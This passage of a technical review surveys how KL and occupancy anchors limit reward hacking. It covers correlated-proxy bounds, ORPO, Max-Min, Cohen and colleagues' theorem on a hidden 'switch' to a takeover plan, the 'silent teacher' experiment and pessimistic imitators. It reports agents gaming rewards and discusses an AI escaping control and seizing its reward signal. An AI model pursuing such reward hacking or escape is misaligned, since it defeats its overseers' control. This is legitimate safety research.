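Deviating from the base policy less often does not change the sign of the bound, because the proxy gain and √χ² shrink in proportion. If an agent follows a new policy on one run in ten and the base policy on the rest, both are a tenth as large as if it always followed the new policy. The bound also cannot certify every real improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true utility, but the bound is not positive for any policy. For every such r, it also constructs an environment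 in which maximising the bound yields the best possible policy.

The paper's claim is therefore weaker than the talk's phrase might suggest. Copying the base policy always makes the bound zero, so an agent that truly maximises the bound cannot do worse than the base policy, and therefore cannot be reward hacking. Whether it does better depends on the task. A designer who knows r can find out by estimating the right-hand side of the theorem.

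### Why the anchor compares time spent

The usual anchor for language models compares action probabilities at each step. The traffic simulation shows how this comparison can miss harmful behaviour. An agent rewarded for average speed learns to park its car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then moves faster because it no longer has to make room for merging cars, but the cars stuck on the ramp never finish their commutes.

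Suppose, for illustration, that a human driver stopped on a ramp has a 90% chance of still being stopped one second later. If a car stops there and never moves off, the KL divergence between its action distribution and the human's is log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats, each second. A penalty that averages KL over time stays at about 0.1 nats however long the car waits. But the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures is 99 if human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on ramps and this car spends all of its time there. A limit on total KL over the whole drive would also catch the car, since the KL adds up to about 63 nats after ten minutes.

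Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the weakness is general. For every r and almost every way of penalising differences between action distributions, there is an environment where an agent improves its penalised score but loses true utility. In their construction, the base policy has a tiny chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one it can never leave, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad state. Doubling that chance hardly changes the action probabilities but raises the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states from about a half to about two-thirds.

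The difference disappears for a chatbot that gets a prompt, writes one response and receives one score, because that response is its entire behaviour, but the difference remains when a language model works over many turns or uses tools.

### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can compute occupancy measures directly in a large environment. The paper's method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates their ratio with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. Each round of training goes as follows:

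1. Run the agent and the base policy, and collect the states and actions each produces.
2. Train the discriminator to guess which policy a given state and action came from. A perfect discriminator's output equals log[agent(s,a)/base(s,a)].
3. Estimate χ² by averaging the ratio minus one over the agent's data.
4. Subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, larger where the ratio is larger.
5. Update the agent on the adjusted rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

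The discriminator's output enters the penalty as an exponent, so a small error in that output can produce a huge penalty. The implementation capped the penalty and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Training crashed without the cap, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed little. These fixes weaken the penalty on extreme ratios, where χ² is meant to be strictest.

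### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared anchors on five tasks, each with a known way to hack the proxy.

- In the traffic task, the base policy imitates a standard formula for human driving.
- In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels. The proxy leaves out political cost, and the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
- In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to simulated diabetic patients. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, the true utility is the patient's health risk, and the base policy imitates a standard insulin controller.
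- In the language model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true utility.
- In the tomato task, a robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best strength found for each anchor. Higher is better.

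| Anchor | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Copy the base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action probabilities, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action probabilities, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Time in each state, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
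| Time in each state, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Time in each state and action, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Time in each state and action, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Train on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every unanchored agent did far worse than the base policy, but in every task at least one anchored agent beat the base policy. Occupancy anchors mattered most in the pandemic and glucose tasks, where anchoring action probabilities gave essentially no improvement. In the traffic task, which the on-ramp example comes from, action anchors did nearly as well as the best occupancy anchor. The case for χ² over KL is weaker, since KL did better in the pandemic task. For the language model, the main advantage of χ² was reliability. A judge model preferred the χ²-anchored model's responses to the base policy's about 53% of the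 time, with little variation between runs, whereas one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking, with a 12% win rate.

The best anchored agent closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only about a fifth of it in the pandemic task. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, see a general tension in anchoring between suppressing hacking and allowing legitimate improvement. Their alternative agent rejects any new experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that scores lower under its current value estimate. It has no base policy to stay near. In seven small tasks it did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but it must start with experience that contains no hacking.

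The results are good evidence that anchored agents can improve on a base policy, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains why. Each anchor's strength was chosen by looking at the true reward, which a real designer could not do. In all four tasks with occupancy anchors, the best χ² result came at λ = 0.2σ_U, the value the theorem prescribes when the correlation r is about 0.98. If r was actually lower, the theorem required a stronger anchor than the one that performed best. In theory, the stronger setting λ = σ_U is safe for every r, but in the glucose task the χ² anchor on states and actions scored −113.3 at that setting, well below the base policy's −72.6. Errors in training or in the estimated divergence are the likely cause.

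### Preparing for the worst proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train the agent differently. They imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the true utility, choosing the worst one that still has correlation r with the proxy. The agent maximises what it gets against this adversary, a method they call Max-Min. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, so no second network has to play the part. If G is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is

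r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

Subtracting G² makes this bound tighter than the earlier one, because some of the agent's departure from the base policy goes into raising the proxy and only the remainder can line up with the proxy's errors. For the 0.1-quantilizer in the coding example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.61 to 0.75. But the two bounds cross zero at the same point, so the new one guarantees a gain only where the earlier one already did.

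Liu and colleagues criticise ORPO for relying on the true reward to set the anchor's strength. They also say its discriminator got too few updates in each round, so the estimated ratios were poor and the agent sometimes did things the base policy never does, where the theorem gives no protection. In the traffic environment, the agent spent about 0.04% of its time doing such things. Training the discriminator more thoroughly halved that figure, and Max-Min reduced it to zero.

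The table compares the methods in the follow-up's own runs. The worst-case columns give the change in true utility from the base policy, in standard deviations, if the adversary picks the true utility. They leave out anything the base policy never did.

| Task | True reward, base policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
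| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-Min has the better worst case throughout, but somewhat less true reward in three of the five tasks. Every worst case is negative, and at the assumed correlations neither theorem guaranteed that any of these agents would beat its base policy. Nearly all of them did, because the true utilities were much more favourable to them than the adversary's.

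A variant of the method obtains positive guarantees by restricting the adversary. It assumes that the true utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The guaranteed gains were 0.20 standard deviations in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These guarantees depend on the list of features. When the adversary could use the features of the true reward, some of which the agent had not trained on, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

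### How anyone could know the correlation

Both methods need a value for r, the correlation with a true reward that the designers cannot write down. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and, for each task, chose one that gave a good worst-case score, which does not require knowing the true reward. Max-Min beat the base policy in traffic only at r = 0.3 and 0.4, and in the glucose and pandemic tasks only at 0.7 and above. They suggest starting with a moderate value if nothing better is available, but 0.3 or 0.4 would have left the glucose and pandemic agents worse than their base policies.

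A reward model learned from data offers a more direct route. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true utility's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε, so an error of 10% of the variance would give a correlation of at least 0.9. Fluri, Lang and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low error is not enough by itself, because optimisation moves behaviour away from the data on which the model was accurate. The χ² term is meant to allow for this shift. Measuring the error is a harder problem, because it requires true utilities, and human ratings are only a proxy for these if the raters can be fooled.

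Designers who cannot write down the true utility may still recognise it case by case. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small amount of expert data is often available in fields such as medicine, education and law. Liu and colleagues propose labelling a sample of the base policy's behaviour with its true utility, computing the correlation between the proxy and those labels, and using the low end of a confidence interval to be safe. With 100 labelled cases and a measured correlation of 0.9, the standard interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93.

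That interval is trustworthy only if rare cases do not matter much, and in the coding example it can fail badly. Suppose tampering does serious damage, with a true utility of −100. Although only one demonstrator in 10,000 tampers, this reduces the correlation between proxy and true utility to almost exactly zero, so the theorem offers no protection. A sample of 1,000 labelled demonstrations has a 90% chance of containing no tampering. In such a sample the measured correlation would be 1, because the proxy is exactly right about everything else. The formula would then set λ to zero, and the designers would remove the anchor from an agent that then tampers every time. They would need about 30,000 labelled demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing tampering at least once.

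## The objection that a learned imitator permits what no human would do

The guarantees for quantilizers and for correlated proxies compare an agent with its base policy. If the base policy is a learned model of humans, designers still need a way to ensure that an agent close to the model is also close to the humans. Cohen and colleagues argue that there is no reliable way to do this with a KL anchor. Their paper, presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, combines a proof about an idealised imitator with an experiment on a language model.

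### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that KL divergence does not. Suppose a human always calls tails. An imitator predicts tails 99% of the time and heads 1% of the time, and an agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and KL(human ‖ imitator) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But KL(agent ‖ human) is infinite, because the agent sometimes calls heads and the human never does. A more accurate imitator would not change this unless its probability of heads were exactly zero.

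Developers train imitators by rewarding them for giving high probability to what people actually did, which amounts to minimising KL(human ‖ imitator). If people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a small probability p, this adds only about p nats to the imitator's loss each time the situation comes up. Cutting p from one in a million to one in a billion reduces that loss by less than a millionth of a nat, which is too little to have much effect on training. But if an anchored agent always takes the action, the same cut raises KL(agent ‖ imitator) from 13.8 to 20.7 nats. The anchor therefore relies on very small probabilities, which training does least to correct.

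Proposition 1 shows only that trouble is possible. To show that it is likely, Cohen and colleagues need to know which unlikely actions an imitator fails to rule out, so they consider an ideal form of prediction.

### Predicting with every program at once

A Bayesian imitator takes a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about the human. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, treats every computer program that makes predictions as a hypothesis.

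The starting weights favour short programs. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of a job, written K, is the length of the shortest program that does it. Printing "yes" forever has low complexity, while printing a particular list of a thousand random digits has high complexity because the program has to contain the digits.

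Since each program is part of the average, the probability the imitator gives any sequence of events is at least the program's starting weight times the probability the program gives that sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives the method's main guarantee from this inequality. The standard measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. Over a sequence of any length, the imitator's total log loss in bits exceeds that of any given program by at most the program's length. The average excess per observation therefore shrinks towards zero, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) also notes. If some program describes how the human demonstrators behave, the imitator eventually predicts them about as well as that program does.

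An anchored agent can exploit the same inequality, which sets a minimum probability for whatever any short program would do, even if no human would ever do it.

### A hypothesis with a hidden switch

Theorem 1 concerns an unprecedented event E, meaning a condition that no earlier point in the history has met. The history includes the human record and whatever the agent has done since. E can be any condition that a program can check. The paper's example is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

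Suppose E has just happened for the first time. Let U be the agent's utility function, and let v be any level of expected utility below the highest that the agent's own model of the world says it can reach. Then there is a plan that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(plan ‖ imitator) < [K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d] × log 2

where the divergence, in nats, covers everything from that moment to the end of the agent's life. The number u is v multiplied by the probability of the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The paper prints the bound with a division by log 2. Its proof supports the multiplication, which gives a figure about half as large.)

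The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the human. Write a twin that runs the original program until E happens, then searches for a plan worth more than v and follows it.
2. The twin needs extra code to recognise E, compute U, know when its search has succeeded and tie these parts together. Their combined length is the sum in square brackets. If that is 30 bits, the twin starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, or about one part in a billion.
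3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions. No amount of human data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
4. Every hypothesis about the human has a twin of this kind. When E happens, the twins together therefore hold at least one part in a billion of the total weight.
5. All the twins now predict the same plan. The imitator must give any course of action at least a billionth of the probability that the plan gives it, so following the plan for ever costs at most log(2³⁰), or about 21 nats.

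The human's own behaviour can be as complicated as it likes, since each twin reuses the original program and pays only for the switch.

The penalty stays fixed because the imitator treats the agent's actions as evidence about the human. Suppose the twins hold a millionth of the weight, and the other hypotheses give each action in the plan a probability of one in ten. Each time the agent follows the plan, the twins' weight relative to the other hypotheses grows tenfold. After six actions the twins hold half the weight, and from then on the imitator assigns increasing probability to the rest of the plan.

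| Actions taken under the plan | Total cost against the imitator (nats) | Total cost against a human who takes each action one time in ten (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 2,303 |

If the human would never take one of these actions, the last column is infinite.

### How large the one-off cost is

Cohen and colleagues find K(u) the hardest of the bound's four terms to interpret. The twin needs u to tell when its search has found a good enough plan. K(u) can be roughly estimated because v can be chosen freely to make u a round number. Writing down the size of u takes about 29 bits if the observations so far contain a million bits of surprise, and about 51 bits if they contain a trillion. About seven more bits bring v within 1% of the maximum. K(u) therefore depends on the amount of training data, although Cohen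 and colleagues describe the result as independent of it. The term grows only about as fast as the logarithm of that amount.

The whole switch might therefore use on the order of a hundred bits, or about 70 nats. That would be a tight lifetime budget, because over a million actions it averages 0.00007 nats per action, far below what a per-action limit could rule out. The figure is also only an upper bound on what the switch uses, so it shows that larger budgets are too loose but not that any smaller one is safe.

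The argument that the plan is harmful rests on the earlier claim that pushing a flawed utility function close to its maximum tends to end badly, not on the theorem. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose utility is the sum of its rewards. They suppose that the agent can keep its rewards near the maximum permanently only by escaping human control and taking over the reward signal, and that it is clever enough to see this. The instruction "maximise the sum of rewards" takes very few bits to write down, so a short program can find the catastrophic plan by searching. This makes the plan simple in the sense that matters for the proof, even if every step of carrying it out is intricate.

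The agent also does not need to start in an unprecedented situation. It can copy the imitator, using none of its budget, until something new happens, and then use the whole budget on the switch.

### Why more data barely helps

With more experience, fewer simple events remain that have never happened. An unprecedented event then takes longer to describe, so the twins get longer and the switch incurs a larger penalty. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest in their second month of life. This effect helps only slowly, because by Proposition 2 the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

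The only event the proof requires is reaching a particular time step T. This happens once, and its complexity is roughly that of the number T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and there is always another such number ahead, however much time has passed.

On its own this could be a technicality, because the next simple number might lie far beyond any real agent's lifetime, but nearly the same argument works with powers of two over a realistic period. The next power of two always arrives before the history has doubled in length, and only its exponent needs to be described. Going from a million steps to a trillion raises the exponent from about 20 to about 40, which adds between one and two bits, or about one nat, to the description of the switch. A new real-world condition could trigger the switch just as well as a step count. A model trained on text up to 2026 has no data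 on how people act in 2030, and "the date is in 2030" is an easy condition to check. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Solomonoff induction gives a very low probability to the idea that people will turn into reward maximisers on a round-numbered date. But the anchor's penalty is logarithmic, so even a probability of one in a billion adds only about 21 nats.

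*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a related measure of novelty, which also shows how rare such opportunities are. The stopping probability of a moment is the chance that a randomly written program, reading the history as it arrives, halts exactly there. Over any history, these probabilities add up to less than one, so fewer than a thousand moments in an agent's life can have a stopping probability above one in a thousand. Moments at which a switch incurs little penalty are therefore a tiny fraction of a long life, but an agent willing to wait needs only one.

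Their paper then uses the same reasoning to design a cautious agent. The agent's model of the world allows for a terrible reward, −L, that never occurs. After a simple unprecedented event E, a fully open-minded agent cannot rule out that this reward is about to start. Its expected utility falls, and a built-in rule hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the agent's optimising part will never be the first to trigger E. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, L must be about a million times 2^C. The agent is as unsure about new situations as the imitator in Theorem 1, but its uncertainty concerns its own future rewards, so it acts cautiously. The design's drawbacks are that it is uncomputable and treats beneficial novelties just like harmful ones.

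### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time but is now far behind it. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, with Mixtral as its base policy, and Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

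The agent had a hard KL budget for each conversation. One output of its network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token, starting at a sixteenth. The program then blended the agent's own distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that amount. Cohen and colleagues raised the budget gradually during training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it learned to collect much less reward than the others.

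With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silence increases the total reward because rewards add up over the conversation and silent exchanges are shorter. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 10, then 256 tokens can hold six ordinary exchanges, which earn at most 6 points, or 25 silent ones, which earn 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges.

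The agent used a large share of its budget on the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so each additional empty line used very little. The agents with 10 nats had too small a budget to change the spacing or reliably force silence, but they used almost all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimised teacher won, with 95% confidence intervals.

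| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by present standards, but the differences are so large that someone reading the transcripts would hardly need a judge to see them. More optimisation made the teacher's behaviour simpler and worse.

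Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same and trained the agents further. The teacher's share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the budget now allowed only half as much divergence per token. The switch to empty lines uses up divergence only once, and in a longer conversation more tokens follow it. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both allow 0.039 nats per token, yet the second produced far more empty lines. They conclude that developers should track total divergence rather than the average per token.

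### Would a human teacher have done it?

The experiment measures the distance between the agent and Mixtral, whereas the objection is about the distance between the agent and people. Cohen and colleagues connect the two by calculating that a 10-nat budget lets the agent do in every conversation what the base policy does in only one of 22,026. They find it implausible that even one in 22,026 real conversations of this type has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, even though it is within 10 nats of the model trained on that data.

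This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has counted. Web text includes blank worksheets and damaged transcripts, so some of the probability that Mixtral gives to empty lines may accurately reflect its data. The argument is also strongest for an agent that falls silent every time. If the agent did so in only half its conversations, this alone would put it more than 10 nats from real teachers only if fewer than about one in two billion real teachers behaved that way. The case is stronger for the 20-nat agents, which did go silent, but their budget covers anything Mixtral does once in 485 million conversations, a rate so low that few people have firm intuitions about it.

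Cohen and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the experiment. Their argument has four parts: an imitator must give some credence to things the human would never do, an optimiser can exploit that credence, plans that nearly maximise reward are simple, and imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. The experiment does not test the third part. Silence is simple under any description and happened to score well on this reward, whereas the plan in the theorem is simple only because a short program can search for it. They also say that Mixtral and the agent were both too weak to show the full theorised failure, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic.

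The experiment did not involve a plan that a person would have to think hard to find. An agent that discovers how to disable its monitoring, for instance, has to carry out many specific steps. A short history of misbehaviour makes an empty line very easy to predict, but it may not do the same for the fifth step of an unfamiliar attack. Whether the base model comes to predict such a plan as readily as Mixtral came to predict silence depends on how well it can infer what a speaker is trying to do. Stronger models are better at that, so the penalty for continuing a complicated plan could fall as base models improve.

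### Whether real networks behave like the ideal

The most obvious objection to Theorem 1 is that no real imitator is a Solomonoff inductor. Researchers disagree about how close neural networks come. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's starting weights, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title. The first paper's formal result includes an upper bound, which is that the approximation never exceeds the true Solomonoff value. This helps little here because the argument against anchoring needs a lower bound on the imitator's probabilities.

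Sterkenburg criticises treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning at all. He also gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor considers no more likely than the alternative. Every real imitator therefore fails to learn some computable patterns, and is not guaranteed to contain a twin for each of its hypotheses.

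Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there is a warning about systems that become more careful and open-minded. The proof supports this reply because it uses much less than the full machinery of Solomonoff induction. It needs only an imitator that can represent the hypothesis "this person behaves normally until something new happens and then pursues a simple goal" and give it more than a negligible weight. Fiction, news and crime reports give a language model many examples of people who behaved normally until something happened. But the theorem's exact arithmetic does not carry over to such a model, so nobody can use the bound to calculate a safe budget for a real one.

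*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, offers indirect support for the idea that the penalty is one-off. It compared the next-token predictions of language models before and after reinforcement learning, at every position in the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. With one training method, which used no KL penalty, the trained and original models nearly agreed at more than 83% of positions. With a more restrictive method, they nearly agreed at more than 98%. On average, the disagreements were largest near the start of a solution. Inserting a small number of the trained model's tokens into the original model's text recovered the gains from training step by step, and inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's text erased them. A few choices can thus redirect a long piece of text that the original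 model then continues almost as the trained one would. Here the redirection improved the mathematics, so the result is evidence about the mechanism but little evidence about harm.

A commenter on the LessWrong question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* says the KL penalty is likely to keep sentences looking natural but put little pressure on long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *Preliminary investigation* that open models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat on coding tasks, although the researchers had told the models about the available exploits in advance.

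David Johnston, replying to the paper on LessWrong, compares the problem to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier. Combining views of the image at several scales helps defend against these, and he suggests doing the same with text, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. A transcript of mutual silence would fail the second check. But summarising two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them, so a summary check that relies on the same imitator's probabilities adds nothing to a limit on total divergence. Johnston's proposal would need a separate model of summaries that is better at recognising what people never do. He notes that an anchor to the real human policy would cover every scale automatically, and that his idea still needs testing.

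### Imitators that are too confident

Theorem 1 assumes an imitator that is uncertain in new situations, but earlier research on robots found imitators that were overconfident there. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robotic hand. Each network predicted an average action and a variance, which should be large wherever the demonstrations give little evidence of what the expert would do. The variance was small near the demonstrations, as expected, but it collapsed to almost zero away from them and kept shrinking as training went on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the underlying limitation, which is that imitation training covers the states that demonstrators visited but not the unfamiliar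 ones that a policy's own errors lead to.

An anchor to such a network is far too tight in unfamiliar states. If the agent and the imitator have the same standard deviation σ and their average actions differ by D, the KL divergence is D²/(2σ²). For a difference of one unit, that is 0.5 nats when σ is 1 but 5,000 nats when σ is 0.01. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training signal grows without limit as the variance shrinks, and found that this made learning slow and unstable.

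These results are an exception to the first part of the argument by Cohen and colleagues, since an overconfident imitator does rule out some actions, though for no good reason. Away from the demonstrations, the network's average prediction is often poor, and the anchor holds the agent to it as firmly as it would to sound human judgement. Language models are closer to the theorem than these networks are, because they choose from a fixed list of tokens and normally give each one some positive probability. Mixtral also adapted to the teacher's silence within a few lines.

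Rudner and colleagues fixed their problem by replacing the imitator with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the demonstrations. Agents anchored to it learned much better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks, because the anchor no longer pulled them towards bad guesses in states the experts had never visited. But this anchor also constrains agents less in unfamiliar states, where, according to Theorem 1, an agent with a flawed reward would make its switch.

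## Anchoring to a cautious imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the anchor but replacing the Bayesian imitator, which cannot rule out actions no human would take. Their replacement is a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action only as much probability as it can be sure the human would give it, and with the remaining probability it asks the human what to do.

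### The rule for acting and asking

The pessimistic imitator weights its hypotheses about the human as a Bayesian imitator does. At each step it then does the following:

1. Rank the hypotheses by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
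3. Add up these probabilities. The sum is usually below one, and the shortfall is the probability of asking the human to choose.

Suppose the coding agent has to speed up a program on hardware its engineers have never used. The imitator has three hypotheses about what an engineer would do.

| | Weight | Tidy the code | Genuine speed-up | Tamper with the timer | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
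| Hypothesis A | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis B | 39% | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis C | 1% | 30% | 20% | 50% | |
| Bayesian imitator | | 81.6% | 17.9% | 0.5% | never |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.005 | | 30% | 10% | 0% | 60% |

At α = 0.05 the imitator drops hypothesis C, which has a weight of 1%. A and B both assign at least 70% to tidying and at least 10% to a genuine speed-up, which leaves 20% for asking. At α = 0.005 the imitator also keeps C, and it asks for help three times as often. If C had assigned a probability of 100% to the engineer tampering, the lowest probability of every action would be zero and the imitator would ask every time.

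An agent that always tampers has a divergence of only 5.3 nats from the Bayesian imitator, which is within a ten-nat budget, but its divergence from either pessimistic imitator is infinite. A drawback of pessimism is that many requests for help have nothing to do with danger. A and B differ only on how often an engineer tidies, and that difference alone makes the agent ask for help one time in five.

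### Why closeness to this imitator implies closeness to the human

If the kept set contains a hypothesis that describes the human exactly, the lowest probability in the set cannot exceed the human's own. So imitator(a) ≤ human(a) for every action a, and therefore

KL(agent ‖ imitator) = Σ agent(a) × log[ agent(a) / imitator(a) ]
≥ Σ agent(a) × log[ agent(a) / human(a) ] = KL(agent ‖ human)

An agent within ten nats of the imitator is thus within ten nats of the human. The same holds for whole sequences of actions, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Cohen and colleagues sum up their principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". If the human would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, so no agent with a finite budget does it.

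The proof requires the true hypothesis to stay in the kept set. If it starts with weight w and α is below δ × w, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because, when the human behaves as the hypothesis says, the reciprocal of its weight does not rise on average. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. A designer who thinks w is one in a million and wants 99% confidence must set α below one in 100 million. If α is too high, the imitator may drop the true hypothesis. In the example, if C were true, the imitator with α = 0.05 would give tidying a probability of 70%, when the engineer tidies only 30% of the time.

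This imitator also handles the hypotheses with a hidden switch. If it keeps one of them alongside the true one, the two agree on almost nothing once the unprecedented event occurs, so it asks for help, and the human's answer is strong evidence against the one with the switch. The original design also updates its weights only on actions the human chose, so an agent that starts on a strange plan cannot make the plan look more human by continuing.

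### How often it asks

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over infinite time is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

If the imitator saw the human's choice at every step, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls would be finite. But it sees a choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, and this adds a third factor that turns the square into a cube.

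A finite sum means that θ must shrink towards zero, but the imitator can still keep asking for help forever. For example, if θ were one over the square root of the step number, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and keep asking indefinitely, more and more rarely. The theorem also does not control when the requests come, so they could cluster in emergencies, when the human has least time to answer.

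The limit can be extremely large. In a small simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, using about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The simulation suggests that an imitator can need far less help in practice than the limit allows, but its hypotheses were built to include the true demonstrator, and their simple structure made the weights easy to calculate.

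The theorem also covers only an imitator acting alone. An optimiser anchored to the imitator may steer into stranger situations and act where the imitator would have asked for help, so the imitator loses answers it would have learned from. The limit on requests therefore does not automatically apply to the optimiser.

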